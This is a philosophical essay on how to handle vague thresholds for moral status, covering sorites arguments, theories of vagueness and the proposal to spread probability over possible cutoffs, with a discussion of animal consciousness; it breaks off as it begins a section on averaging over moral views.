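# Vague Thresholds for Moral Status and Probability Distributions over Cutoffs

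## Why an exact cutoff for moral status looks arbitrary

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal may have moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, but many point to a capacity, such as sentience (the ability to have good or bad experiences) or autonomy (the ability to set ends and choose among them), and hold that a being has moral status once it has enough of that capacity. Such capacities come in degrees, so there must be a cutoff, the exact degree at which moral status begins, yet no particular degree looks like the right one. One suggestion is to spread probability over all the candidate cutoffs instead of looking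 for the correct one, and to base decisions on all the resulting moral views together.

### A series with no place to stop

Suppose 1,001 beings stand in a row, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Being 0 has no sentience, and being 1,000 is as sentient as a healthy adult human. Each being is more sentient than the one before it by one thousandth of the adult human level, a difference too small for any behavioural test or brain scan to detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, being 400 is at 0.4 and being 401 is at 0.401.

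Being 1,000 plainly has moral status. It is hard to believe that losing a thousandth of the scale could take that status away, so being 999 has it too, and the same thought applies to every pair of neighbours down the row. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. Being 1,000 has moral status.
2. For every number n from 1 to 1,000, if being n has moral status, then so does being n − 1.

Applied a thousand times, the second premise implies that being 0, which feels nothing, has moral status. Philosophers call this form of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removed grains of sand from a heap one at a time. The argument works equally well in reverse. If being 0 lacks moral status, and a thousandth more sentience cannot confer it, then the adult human lacks it too.

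In ordinary logic, rejecting the second premise requires accepting that for some number n, being n has moral status and being n − 1 has none. This puts an exact cutoff between two beings that nobody could tell apart. Whichever pair a theorist picks, the intuition behind the argument still applies, because the difference between the two beings seems too small to matter so much.

Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, applies the same argument to the development of one human. Someone choosing between ending a cat and ending a single-celled zygote in an artificial incubator may permissibly end the zygote. Another millisecond of development doesn't seem to change that. But the zygote grows continuously into a three-year-old child, so repeating this step over a hundred billion times leads to the conclusion that one may end the child rather than the cat. Everyone rejects that conclusion,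 yet hardly anyone believes that the binding of a particular strand of protein makes the difference.

Dougherty follows a common definition on which a term is vague when it has borderline cases. A newborn cat is clearly a kitten and a fifteen-year-old cat clearly isn't, but a one-year-old cat is a borderline case. A vague threshold for moral status likewise has clear cases on both sides, borderline cases between them, and no exact cutoff that seems correct. Vagueness usually arises because a property comes in degrees, but Dougherty notes that it doesn't have to. If a morally responsible person typically has rationality, self-governance and a capacity to act on ethical reasons, someone with only some of these traits is a borderline case even if nobody measures how much of each they have.

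### The arbitrariness objection and the usual reply

The sorites is a puzzle about consistency. A theorist could solve it by declaring that moral status begins at being 412, but would then have to explain why it begins there. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) demand such an explanation from every theory with a cutoff. They point out that if some degrees of a capacity are enough for moral status and others aren't, then some degree x suffices while a slightly lower degree, x − 1, doesn't. They argue that nothing motivates treating beings at x and x − 1 so differently, so any threshold for moral status is arbitrary, meaning that its level lacks sufficient justification. For example, a threshold of degree 5 for autonomy is arbitrary if there is no principled reason to prefer 5 to 4 or 6.

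Floris and Timmer's objection to an exact cutoff is easy to confuse with two others. Peter Singer objects to the choice of property, arguing that it is arbitrary to base moral status on membership of the human species. Others object to treating everyone above the cutoff as equals, and ask why differences in mental capacity should matter between mice and dolphins but not between young children and adults. Floris and Timmer's objection still applies if everyone agrees on which capacity matters and on equality above the cutoff. It also applies to higher tiers of moral status, such as the "full" moral status that many philosophers reserve for persons.

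The objection has force because the cutoff has such large consequences. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that such lines attach a momentous moral difference to an insignificant difference in the world. Jeff McMahan, who has defended a threshold of this kind, describes it as "not so much a line as a chasm". Shelly Kagan objects to such a cutoff wherever it is placed, because "the very idea of this sort of sharp cutoff point seems arbitrary and unjustified". There are therefore two objections, one to where the line falls and one to having a sudden jump at all, and a remedy could remove the jump but leave the location just as arbitrary.

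A natural law or a social convention can justify a sharp cutoff on a smooth scale. Chemistry explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, and an exam has a pass mark because the examiners set one. Floris and Timmer point out that moral status has neither kind of backing. No natural law picks out a degree of sentience or autonomy, and social convention would be a poor substitute because conventions about who counts have a bad record. Floris and Timmer also doubt that an all-or-nothing property would help. John Rawls grounded equal status in "moral personality", which a being either has or lacks. But a being has it by having certain underlying abilities to a sufficient degree, so the cutoff for those abilities needs justifying too.

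Most philosophers who have noticed the problem are not much troubled by it. Floris and Timmer find the same reply in Rawls, Allen Buchanan, Ian Carter and Thomas Christiano, and call it the Standard Response. It holds that the threshold is vague but that vagueness is harmless, so the charge of arbitrariness fails. Buchanan grants that "there may be a fuzzy lower boundary" but adds that some cases are uncontroversial. Carter thinks vagueness is inevitable in any threshold this fundamental. The voting age shows how the reply is meant to work. A cutoff of three would clearly be too low and a cutoff of thirty too high, and with some thought the disputed range might shrink to between 16 and 21. The legislature then picks a number somewhat arbitrarily, but this does not undermine the idea of being old enough to vote.

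Floris and Timmer reject the reply for two reasons. They first argue that a vague region must have edges, or it would spread over the whole scale. If the borderline cases run from being 300 to being 700, then something changes between being 299 and being 300, and that change needs justifying as much as the original cutoff did. This argument is incomplete, because the edges of the borderline region might themselves be vague (higher-order vagueness), and a region can lack sharp edges without covering the whole scale. Dusk, for example, has no exact first second, but it doesn't extend to noon. Still, a theorist who wants to treat borderline cases differently in practice will need some rule for where to start, and that rule will face the same objection.

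Their other reason, which is harder to dismiss, concerns the stakes. "You can play outside until it gets dark" is a good rule for a child because ten minutes either way makes little difference, but much more depends on whether a being has moral status. Within the vague region, somebody has to decide whether to treat the being as mattering for its own sake, and if that decision lacks a sufficient reason, so does the enormous difference in treatment that follows from it. Buchanan's uncontroversial cases don't help here, because they fall outside the vague region.

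The Standard Response is also ambiguous. Christiano writes that the threshold can be vague "so that we don't know exactly when we have crossed it", which sounds like there is an exact cutoff whose position is unknown. Buchanan's fuzzy boundary sounds more like there is no exact cutoff. These two situations call for different remedies.

### Three ways of being unsure

Suppose someone has to decide how to treat being 400, but their best evidence only places its degree of sentience somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. This uncertainty is empirical, and better instruments would reduce it.

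Suppose instead that they know being 400 sits at exactly 0.4 and believe morality contains a true cutoff, but can't tell whether it lies at 0.35 or at 0.6. This is moral uncertainty, which *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes as uncertainty about the basic principles of morality itself, in addition to uncertainty about empirical matters such as what an action will cause. A good enough argument might settle where the cutoff lies, but a brain scan would not.

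Suppose someone knows that a being sits at 0.4 on the scale and has heard every argument, but nothing makes 0.35, 0.6 or any other number the correct cutoff. That person isn't missing any fact, so no experiment or argument would reveal a cutoff.

Actual cases combine these problems. A person may be unsure how much a crab feels and how much feeling is enough for moral status, and may also suspect that "enough" has no exact meaning. The problems are still worth separating, because evidence about crabs helps only with the first. Also, a probability that measures someone's ignorance of the crab's nervous system is not obviously the same sort of thing as a number assigned to a cutoff that doesn't exist.

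Floris and Timmer place vague thresholds firmly in the last category. They say this vagueness holds "even if we knew everything there is to know about the entities", and they attribute it to indeterminacy in the world. Complete knowledge of the entities would remove empirical uncertainty, but this doesn't establish indeterminacy, because someone with that knowledge could still be ignorant of where a perfectly sharp moral line runs. Dougherty's definition by borderline cases is more useful because it leaves open what produces those cases, which the main theories of vagueness disagree about.

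### What a borderline case might be

Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp line but nobody can find it. On this theory, some number in the series, perhaps 412, is the first being with moral status, and the second premise of the sorites is false at that point. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the view for ordinary words like "bald". He holds that the way people use the word fixes its boundary precisely, but the boundary shifts with tiny changes in usage that no one can track. Dougherty sets out the consequences of applying this view to ethics. For some pair of embryos that differ microscopically in development, it would be permissible to end the less developed one but not the other. Someone who believed this might reasonably wonder whether permissibility is as important as they had thought. There would also be moral facts that nobody could ever know, which is awkward for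 those who think that moral facts must be able to guide action. Neither point refutes the theory, but both make a hidden line harder to accept for "wrong" than for "bald".

Supervaluationists hold that many cutoffs are admissible and that nothing selects one of them. They call each way of making a vague term exact a precisification. Suppose the admissible precisifications of "has moral status" put the cutoff anywhere from being 300 to being 700. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So it is true that being 800 has moral status, false that being 200 does, and indeterminate whether being 500 does. "There is an exact cutoff" is true, since every precisification has one, but no statement of the form "the cutoff is at being n" is true. This odd result is how the theory blocks the sorites without drawing the line between any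 particular pair of neighbours.

Pruss (2021), in *Vagueness about moral obligation*, argues that supervaluationism cannot work for obligation. He says that moral obligation overrides all other normative properties. Each precisification of "obligation" would be a normative property, and only one property can override all the others, so at most one precisification is admissible. This argument applies to moral status only to the extent that having status means being owed overriding obligations. A utilitarian who thinks that status just means having one's interests counted could set it aside. Dougherty has a more general worry about theories on which linguistic usage fixes the boundaries of moral words. A person agonising over a borderline wrong action should not find her problem solved by a linguistic anthropologist who reports that her community's usage of "wrong" covers it. This worry also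 applies to epistemicism of Williamson's kind.

A third group gives up the assumption that every statement is either wholly true or wholly false. On a simple version, "being n has moral status" is true to degree n/1,000, so it is wholly false of being 0, half true of being 500 and wholly true of being 1,000. In one standard logic of this kind, an "if … then" statement falls short of full truth by exactly as much as truth drops from its first part to its second. Every step of the sorites is therefore true to degree 0.999, which explains why each one seems acceptable, but over a thousand steps the losses of 0.001 add up to the full drop from truth to falsehood. This approach requires revising ordinary logic, and Pruss dismisses all such "deviant" logics in one half-joking line. Another worry is that the exact degrees look as arbitrary as an exact cutoff. The theory is also easy to confuse with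 graded status, the view that moral status itself rises by degrees with the capacity. Saying it is half true that a being has moral status is different from saying the being has half as much moral status, even if the two claims might lead to similar treatment.

### The proposal: a distribution over cutoffs

Floris and Timmer accept that if a threshold were merely vague, people could use precautionary or expected-value principles to handle the borderline cases without changing the theory of moral status. The proposal to put probabilities on the cutoff is an approach of this kind, though it came up in a discussion of a different topic.

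People who always choose the option with the highest expected value (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) can end up pursuing tiny chances of enormous payoffs, a tendency known as fanaticism. One way to avoid this is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists four objections to this approach: the choice of threshold is arbitrary, the principles of good decision-making would change abruptly at it, important outcomes are ignored, and the approach gives bad advice or none about choices among options below the threshold. The first two objections can also be made against a sentience cutoff for moral status, because its location seems arbitrary and moral status would change abruptly there.

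Michael St. Jules answered in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that one could raise similar objections to sharp lines around consciousness, pleasure, unpleasantness and desire, if it turned out to be vague whether some systems are capable of them. Nobody would stop caring about pleasure because of that vagueness. He proposed to "just put a probability distribution over the threshold". The distribution might be uniform over an interval from a to b, with 0 ≤ a < b ≤ 1, so that every point in the interval counts equally as a candidate. Each candidate threshold yields its own normative view, and a non-fanatical method for handling moral uncertainty combines these views. His example is a moral parliament, in which delegates represent the views in proportion to their probability.

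The threshold in the comment is therefore one for ignoring small probabilities, with consciousness, pleasure and desire as analogies. But much of the argument depends on the analogy. St. Jules reasons that people will need some way to handle vagueness in the things they care about, and that the same approach will work for small probabilities. Applying the proposal to cutoffs for moral status therefore returns it to the kind of case on which the argument is based.

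He anticipates the objection that if each exact threshold is objectionable, a collection of exact thresholds with probabilities attached looks like a collection of objectionable views. He replies that someone could hold a single view that gives the same verdict as the parliament in every case, and judge that view on its own merits. If the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1, this view ignores no important outcome, still gives guidance on small probabilities, and contains no point at which the principles suddenly change. In the series of beings, a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 would put 40 per cent of the delegates behind the moral status of being 400 and 40.1 per cent behind that of being 401, so the sudden jump becomes a gradual increase, at least in seats in the parliament.

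St. Jules acknowledges that the choice of distribution may still look arbitrary. He considers this "a much weaker objection" because arbitrary-looking numbers are hard to avoid anywhere in ethics, including in any precise trade-off between one pleasure and another. He also concedes that the view may seem ad hoc, and says that treating vagueness like normative uncertainty is one possibility among others that he happens to like. He calls this treatment independently plausible, but his comment doesn't argue for this, and the proposal depends on it. A parliament of moral views is meant for people who don't know which view is correct. Epistemicists can say they are in exactly this position about the cutoff, but supervaluationists and people who believe in degrees of truth have to explain what the probabilities are probabilities of.

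## Deciding whether a vague cutoff may be treated like an unknown one

A uniform distribution over cutoffs from 0 to 1 gives a weight of 0.4 to the claim that being 400 has moral status. People with different views of vagueness can all accept this number, but they may still disagree about whether to treat it like a 40 per cent chance of rain, which is a reason both to take an umbrella and to check the forecast again.

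### What the numbers could stand for

For an epistemicist, 0.4 is an ordinary credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A careful person might be 40 per cent confident that the first being with moral status comes no later than being 400. Exactly one candidate for the first being is correct, so the credences across the candidates must add up to one. This requires believing in a sharp but hidden line. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the usual view, on which the indeterminacy at the margins of a vague concept is real, and compares such a concept to a slide that is out of focus. People who hold this view don't suppose that the concept has a hidden sharp boundary.

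Supervaluationists can assign numbers to vague claims without supposing that there is an unknown cutoff. David Lewis, in *General Semantics* (1970), and Hans Kamp, in *Two Theories about Adjectives* (1975), suggested measuring the set of precisifications on which a sentence is true. If "being 400 has moral status" is true on 40 per cent of them, it is true to degree 0.4. Kamp wanted such degrees partly to explain comparisons. On his account, one person is cleverer than another if "clever" is true of her to a higher degree. The measure obeys the same rules as a probability, but it describes a proportion of precisifications rather than uncertainty about where the cutoff lies. Acting on it requires a way to weight the precisifications, because a list of the admissible ones doesn't show whether a cutoff at being 310 counts as much as one at being 500. It also requires a reason to let the size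 of a set guide a choice.

Dorothy Edgington's *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997) calls a statement's closeness to clear truth its "verity", and argues that verities obey the probability rules. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. In the simplest degree theories, the value of "A and B" is the lower of the two values, so "being 500 has moral status and also lacks it" comes out half true. Under Edgington's rules its verity is zero, which is more sensible. Her rules also suit the row of beings, where "being n has moral status and being n − 1 doesn't" has a verity of 0.001 for every pair of neighbours. These thousand verities add up to one, the verity of the claim that there is a cutoff somewhere. But a verity of 0.4 is not a 40 per cent credence, since someone can be certain that the verity is 0.4.

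The weights could also belong to rival moral views that each contain an exact standard, as in St. Jules's description of his proposal. Someone might be undecided between a view on which simple pains are enough for moral status and a more demanding view on which a being must also care about its future. Her credences would then measure ordinary moral uncertainty rather than vagueness. However, a person who is convinced that no exact standard is correct gives these views no credence, individually or together. Any weights she still assigns them are shares of influence, and she needs a reason to divide influence among them at all.

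### Whether beliefs about vague matters obey the probability rules

Hartry Field argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000) that someone who thinks a matter indeterminate may have credences in a claim and its negation that sum to less than one. On his model, a person's credence in a claim is the probability she gives to its being determinately true. Suppose she is 30 per cent confident that being 500 clearly has moral status, 20 per cent confident that it clearly lacks moral status, and 50 per cent confident that it is a borderline case. Her credence is then 0.3 that it has moral status and 0.2 that it doesn't. The remaining 0.5 is her confidence that there is no fact of the matter. If she becomes certain that the case is borderline, both credences fall to zero.

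A distribution over cutoffs can't represent this person, because the probabilities that the cutoff lies at or below being 500 and that it lies above must add up to one. One reason Field wants the gap is that Williamson had challenged supervaluationists to explain how their indeterminacy differs from ignorance. According to Robert Williams (2017) in *Indeterminate Oughts*, Field answers that people have a different attitude to indeterminacy. A supervaluationist who treats the distribution as a credence can no longer give that answer. But a person whose credences are both zero can't use them to weigh her options when she decides how to treat being 500.

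Stephen Schiffer, in *Vagueness and Partial Belief* (2000), argues that partial belief about borderline cases breaks the probability rules in another way. In an example in his style, a man is borderline bald and borderline thin, and someone who sees him in good light believes to degree 0.5 that he is bald and to degree 0.5 that he is thin. Baldness and thinness are unrelated, so if her beliefs worked like probabilities, she should believe that he is both to degree 0.25. But "He is bald and thin" seems about as borderline as either of its parts, so 0.5 seems right.

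The difference matters for any view on which moral status requires several capacities. If five unrelated conditions are necessary and a being is halfway on each, multiplication gives about 0.03 and Schiffer's reasoning gives 0.5. A defender of probabilities cannot explain the 0.5 for "bald and thin" by saying that the two words have linked precisifications, because the same reasoning also gives 0.5 to "bald and not thin", "thin and not bald" and "neither". These four combinations exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities should sum to one, but here they sum to two.

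Edgington uses comparisons between cases to argue for the probability rules. Suppose moral status requires both enough sentience and enough autonomy. One being clearly has enough sentience but is halfway on autonomy, and another is halfway on both. The first has a better claim to moral status. Multiplying the values preserves this ranking, giving 0.5 and 0.25, but taking the lower value gives both beings 0.5. This comparison is more persuasive than the intuition about the bald, thin man because it depends only on which case is better, not on anyone's sense of an exact number. It gives someone who wants to use numbers for vague matters a reason to choose Edgington's rules, though it doesn't show that people's actual half-beliefs follow them.

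Vague claims also work as evidence. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, considers someone who learns only that Harry is bald. This should make her somewhat more confident that Harry has one hair and somewhat less confident that he has 30,000, a number that would make him a borderline case. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.5 in each number, and would be 50 per cent confident that Harry is bald if he had 30,000 hairs. The usual rule for updating on evidence then raises her credence in one hair to two thirds. If she instead had zero credence that a man with 30,000 hairs is bald, the same rule would make her certain that Harry has only one, which seems too strong. Spencer admits that the premises behind such examples deserve scrutiny, but the examples suggest that middling credences in borderline claims are useful, at least when the precise facts are also uncertain.

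But no research could narrow a spread that comes from vagueness alone. Williams points out that people with ordinary uncertainty can wonder about the answer, gather evidence and hope for one result, and that all of this seems out of place for someone who knows there is no fact to find. Suppose a being's degree of sentience lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and the distribution over cutoffs is uniform from 0 to 1. A perfect brain scan would reveal the exact degree, and the weight on the being's moral status would then equal that degree, so no scan could move the weight to 0 or 1. A charity that mistook the whole spread for ignorance might keep funding studies that could never settle whether the being has moral status.

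This doesn't help to choose between theories of vagueness, because research can't find the epistemicist's line either. The line moves with usage, so any guess about its position could easily have been wrong, and Williamson holds that even a correct guess therefore isn't knowledge. Epistemicists can still wonder where the line is, since they think there is one.

### Choosing when there is no fact about what one ought to do

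A person still has to act, even if her credences are in disarray. Williams imagines someone who may have promised, at a drunken party, to vote for Mary in an election, and who now thinks that Fred has better policies. She remembers exactly what she said and how drunk she was, but it was a borderline case of promising. If promises are binding, it is indeterminate whether she ought to vote for Mary. Williams asks what usable advice a moral theory could give her, which he calls a decision-ought question. If indeterminacy produces ordinary uncertainty, she should get the same advice as someone who had forgotten what she said. Spreading probability over cutoffs also assumes that indeterminacy produces ordinary uncertainty.

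The bet is complicated even for people who believe in a hidden line. Suppose a rescue has a value of 1 if being 500 has moral status and 0 if it doesn't, while the alternative is certain to have a value of 0.8. If uncertainty about the cutoff is factual, someone with a credence of 0.5 that being 500 has moral status should value the rescue at 0.5 and take the alternative. Williams thinks uncertainty about morality itself shouldn't affect what one ought to do in this way. If uncertainty about the cutoff is uncertainty about morality, the rescue is worth either 1 or 0, and because the person deciding can't know which, they can't know what to do.

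Williams leans towards calling the uncertainty factual, because the agent knows the moral rule and is only unsure how to apply it. But he finds no compelling argument either way, since one could also say that she knows everything about the case except what value morality assigns to it. If the uncertainty is factual, she can use the version of the method that averages the outcomes, and a moral parliament would be the wrong tool. Using a parliament also presupposes that moral uncertainty should affect choices, which Williams denies.

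Williams also reports Ruth Chang's argument against treating hard comparisons of value as uncertain ones. Someone is torn between donating to an arts charity and to a charity for the homeless, and either choice seems permissible. If this were uncertainty about which is better, the expected values would have to be exactly equal, and an extra penny for one charity would settle the matter, which it doesn't. Choices about borderline beings may be similar. If a distribution gives being 500 a weight of exactly 0.5, a trivial benefit can tip a balanced decision, even though the person deciding would find it as hard as before.

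Philosophers who revise classical logic can sometimes avoid the problem. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird that values an outcome by the number of blue things in it. Suppose, similarly, that the value of a rescue is the number of beings with moral status it saves. One rescue saves a single clear case and another saves two borderline cases. In classical logic, counting the beings that have moral status is equivalent to counting those for which it is *true* that they have it. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two rules differ, and the two borderline beings contribute nothing under the second. If borderline claims are both true and false, as some philosophers hold, the two beings count in full. If truth comes in degrees, the rule can add the degrees, so two beings at 0.6 contribute 1.2 and two at 0.4 contribute 0.8. Of these views, only the degree theory gives sums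 like those of the distribution method, and it does so without requiring any uncertainty.

In some cases it is still indeterminate what one ought to do, and Williams again thinks the degree theorist handles these best. Suppose someone has promised the bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The most usable rules for the other nonclassical theories permit both, though she should obviously bring the spoon. A degree theorist can tell her to choose the option whose permissibility is true to the highest degree, which is the spoon. If she could bring only the fork or a red knife, the same rule would favour the fork.

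Williams notes that the parallel rule for uncertainty, choosing the option most likely to be permissible, has well-known counterexamples. Suppose full protection for being 500 is right if it has moral status, no protection is right if it doesn't, and partial protection is slightly wrong in either case. Someone following the rule would never choose partial protection, even though it might be the sensible hedge.

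Williams prefers an approach without hedging, which he calls mind making. On his version of supervaluationism, one precisification is correct but it is indeterminate which. For the purpose of deciding, an option is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible. The person at the party may resolve that what she said was a promise or that it wasn't, and nobody who stays neutral on that question can criticise her. But she has to stick to her resolution in similar cases. Someone who pays £10 to spare being 500 an injury on Monday, and accepts £5 to inflict the same injury on Tuesday, ends up with one injury and £5 less. If she had done nothing on Monday and refused on Tuesday, there would still have been one injury but she would have lost no money, which is better wherever the cutoff lies.

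Mind making is an alternative to the distribution, not a justification for it. If partial protection is wrong on every precisification, Williams's rule forbids it, even if it looks like a reasonable compromise. The rule also permits two farmers to make opposite resolutions about the same borderline animals and keep them for life. Williams accepts that people will feel uneasy about this, especially when the stakes are high, because they could so easily have decided the other way. This unease resembles Floris and Timmer's complaint about the stakes of vague thresholds.

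### Where moral vagueness comes from

Floris and Timmer say that the vagueness of thresholds is in the world. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) argues that robust moral realists should accept a similar claim. These realists think that moral properties are part of the basic structure of reality and don't depend on how anyone thinks or talks. Schoenfield counts vagueness as being in the world if it would remain even for people who spoke a perfect language and knew everything. She argues by eliminating the alternatives.

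She imagines a community just like ours except that its members call a father's 50-second lapse of attention in a playground "permissible", where we would call it impermissible. If such a small difference in usage changes what the word refers to, then a linguistic anthropologist could settle moral questions with survey data about usage. If it doesn't, something else must keep the reference the same in both communities. Perhaps one property is best suited to guiding practical reasoning and everyone's word "permissible" refers to it, but then the word is precise. Or several properties may be equally suitable, in which case no amount of agreement among speakers could reduce them to one, and the vagueness doesn't come from the way people speak.

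Epistemicists face a related difficulty, because a realist who denies that the cutoff shifts with word usage can't use Williamson's explanation of why nobody can find it. Schoenfield considers Roy Sorensen's alternative, on which borderline truths are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. She objects that this could work only for contingent truths, and basic moral truths are presumably necessary.

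The argument applies only to robust realists, and several philosophers have resisted it. Wen offers an account, suited to a more minimal realism, on which the reference of moral words does shift with usage. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that various recent arguments against the epistemicist treatment of moral vagueness fail, and that epistemicists can learn something about normative ethics from the sorites. Domosławski (2022) defends Williamson's theory of reference, including its application to moral terms. The distribution method also doesn't depend much on whether anyone can explain why the line is unknowable, because if there is a line and a person can't find it, she needs credences about where it is either way.

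Even if Schoenfield is right, vagueness in the world needn't rule out probabilities. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that the future is open, so it may be indeterminate whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, but they think people should still be uncertain about this in the ordinary way. Williams regards the underlying theory, which he developed with Barnes, as the most promising basis for treating indeterminate oughts as uncertain ones. The analogy is imperfect, because everyone will know by tomorrow evening whether the trains ran, but no similar event will settle the cutoff for moral status.

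### Whether a vague line can matter for its own sake

Andrew Bacon, in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), accepts credences about vague matters but denies that it is rational to care about a vague matter for its own sake. If he is right, we might be able to assign probabilities to possible cutoffs but have no use for them, because once the precise facts about a being are settled, nobody should care which side of the cutoff it falls on.

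Spencer thinks this is plausible for pain. Suppose a sensation is painful to an exact degree and is a borderline case of pain. Someone who prefers that it not be a pain, with its painfulness held fixed, is in effect hoping that the threshold for pain is high. That hope is bizarre, since the sensation will feel the same either way. It is also bizarre to know everything about a relationship and still want it to count as a "friendship".

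But Spencer argues that morality is different. In an example of Schoenfield's, a father named Darryl looks at his phone for 30 seconds while his two-year-old plays in the park, and this is a borderline case of permissible inattention. Even when he knows all the precise facts, a decent father will hope that he didn't wrong his daughter. If he didn't care, people would worry about him. Spencer also gives a more formal argument. Suppose it is borderline whether one precise outcome is better than another. It seems rational to prefer the first on the assumption that it is better, and to be indifferent on the assumption that it isn't. Anyone with these preferences must care whether it is better, not just about the precise facts. Bacon would have to say that it is sometimes irrational to prefer what is morally better.

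Moral status resembles both examples. If someone knows that a being feels to degree 0.4, it would be odd for her to hope that 0.4 falls short of "sentient", but if she had killed the being for food, it would not be odd for her to hope that it lacked moral status. If "has moral status" is just a label for having enough sentience, the case is like pain, and she should attend to how much the being feels, without needing a cutoff or a distribution. If moral status is a further moral fact, like permissibility, the location of the threshold can matter even if it is vague. People who hold threshold views usually think of moral status in this second way, because they think that crossing the threshold changes what others owe to the being.

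### When many animals are borderline cases

In the row of beings, each one has an exact degree of sentience and only "enough" is vague. Some philosophers think that consciousness itself is vague. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Borderline Consciousness* (2021), argues that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary somewhere in an apparent continuum, or there are borderline cases. He thinks anyone with a broadly scientific outlook should reject the first three. Opponents say that they can't conceive of an experience that is neither present nor absent. Schwitzgebel replies that they expect too much of conceivability, because to imagine what a borderline experience is like, one would have to imagine a definite experience.

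Jonathan Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, regards this kind of vagueness as mild. It affects creatures in transition between conscious and non-conscious life, and perhaps few living species are in that position. He is more worried about a radical indeterminacy that would affect birds, fish, insects and octopuses all at once.

Birch's argument concerns materialists who hold that consciousness is a physical property but that people's concept of it has no definition in physical terms. People acquire the concept by attending to their own experiences and thinking of "this sort of thing". Whenever they do this, they have both a functional property, such as information becoming widely available across the brain, and the particular neural activity that produces it in mammals. Birch, following David Papineau, argues that nothing in the concept or its use could determine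 which of the two it refers to. A bird or an octopus may well have the functional property without the mammalian neural activity, in which case it is indeterminate whether the animal is conscious. Since Birch holds that conscious interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a behaviourally similar being without consciousness, it is also indeterminate how much priority the animal's interests deserve.

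Further experiments wouldn't help determine what the word "conscious" refers to. Birch cites a study in which octopuses groomed the site of an acid injection and came to prefer chambers where they had received a local anaesthetic. This is good evidence that octopuses represent injury as bad, but not evidence of which property the word refers to. Nicholas Shea has suggested that the concept refers to whichever property explains why people's predictions about consciousness succeed, such as the prediction that someone will remember what they consciously saw. Birch replies that both properties explain these successes equally well, one in terms of mental functions and the other in terms of neurons.

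Birch then considers four ways to manage the indeterminacy, and all of them trouble him.

1. Following Williams, people may treat an indeterminate animal as conscious or as non-conscious, provided they are consistent. Birch finds this tolerable for a few borderline species but not when one arbitrary decision governs a person's dealings with nearly all non-mammals.
2. People must treat the animal as conscious wherever it might suffer, exactly as they would treat a clear case. This is modelled on precaution under uncertainty. But if someone can save only one of two beings from torture, it seems relevant that one is determinately conscious and the other isn't.
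3. People must treat the animal as conscious wherever it might suffer, but the interests of determinately conscious beings always come first.
4. People must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but give determinately conscious beings some extra weight.

Birch objects that the last two options favour beings with mammalian neurons because the people deciding are mammals. He imagines a bird species that evolves human-level thought and forms its own concept of consciousness by attending to its own experiences. By the same reasoning, these birds could give humans lower priority because human brains are made differently. The fourth option also needs a number for the extra weight, and Birch sees no principled way to choose one.

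A distribution would lead to something like the fourth option. If someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the two candidate properties, a parrot's suffering might count for half as much as a rat's, and the thinking birds would discount mammals in the same way. In this case, the probabilities discount a being for how its brain is built, not for how little it may feel. Birch's objection has much less force against a distribution over degrees of sentience. He allows that the last two options might be adequate for mild indeterminacy, where the borderline cases are few and transitional.

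In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), Leonard Dung defends the moral importance of sentience against such arguments. He argues that physicalists have to concede only moderate indeterminacy, and that sentience can still help determine which beings have moral status. If he is right, Birch's radical problem reduces to the mild one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anything, such as the concept's role in successful predictions, can favour one of the two properties over the other.

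### What each theory of vagueness permits

Epistemicism justifies the method if moral uncertainty should affect choices at all, or if uncertainty about the cutoff counts as factual. The theory of Barnes and her colleagues does the same for people who believe that the vagueness is in the world. People who hold either theory don't need to explain why the weights sum to one, but they do have to defend a controversial theory. Many people meant to reject epistemicism's hidden line when they called the threshold vague.

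Degree theorists who follow Edgington use degrees of truth that obey the rules of probability, and Williams's version of the bower bird's rule shows how such degrees could enter into the value of an outcome. They still need a moral principle that a borderline being counts in proportion to the degree to which it has moral status. That principle may be attractive, but it doesn't follow from a theory of truth.

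For most supervaluationists, the method can only be a policy, because their theory allows a measure over precisifications but doesn't require anyone to act on it. MacFarlane's theory in *Vagueness as Indecision* suits the method better, because on it vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines and is tied to plans for action. Someone undecided between cutoffs might plan to give each some influence. She could defend this plan by its results, such as avoiding sudden jumps in treatment, but not as the best estimate of an unknown fact.

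Putting a probability distribution over cutoffs is not supported by views on which borderline claims deserve no credence, as in Field's model, or partial beliefs that break the probability rules, as Schiffer holds. Mind making also rules it out, at least where a compromise would be wrong on every precisification. Bacon's view allows the probabilities, but someone who accepts it should investigate what the being can feel rather than where the cutoff is.

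## Turning a spread of cutoffs into a moral weight

Someone who accepts a distribution over cutoffs still needs a way to use it in decisions. If she can protect either an adult human or being 400 from the same injury, but not both, she needs to know the being's moral weight, which is how much its interests count relative to the human's. The simplest way to get a moral weight from a distribution is to average over the cutoffs.

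### Averaging over moral views

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. If someone has credences p₁, p₂, … in moral views that give an option the values v₁, v₂, …, the option's expected choiceworthiness is the weighted average p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest average.

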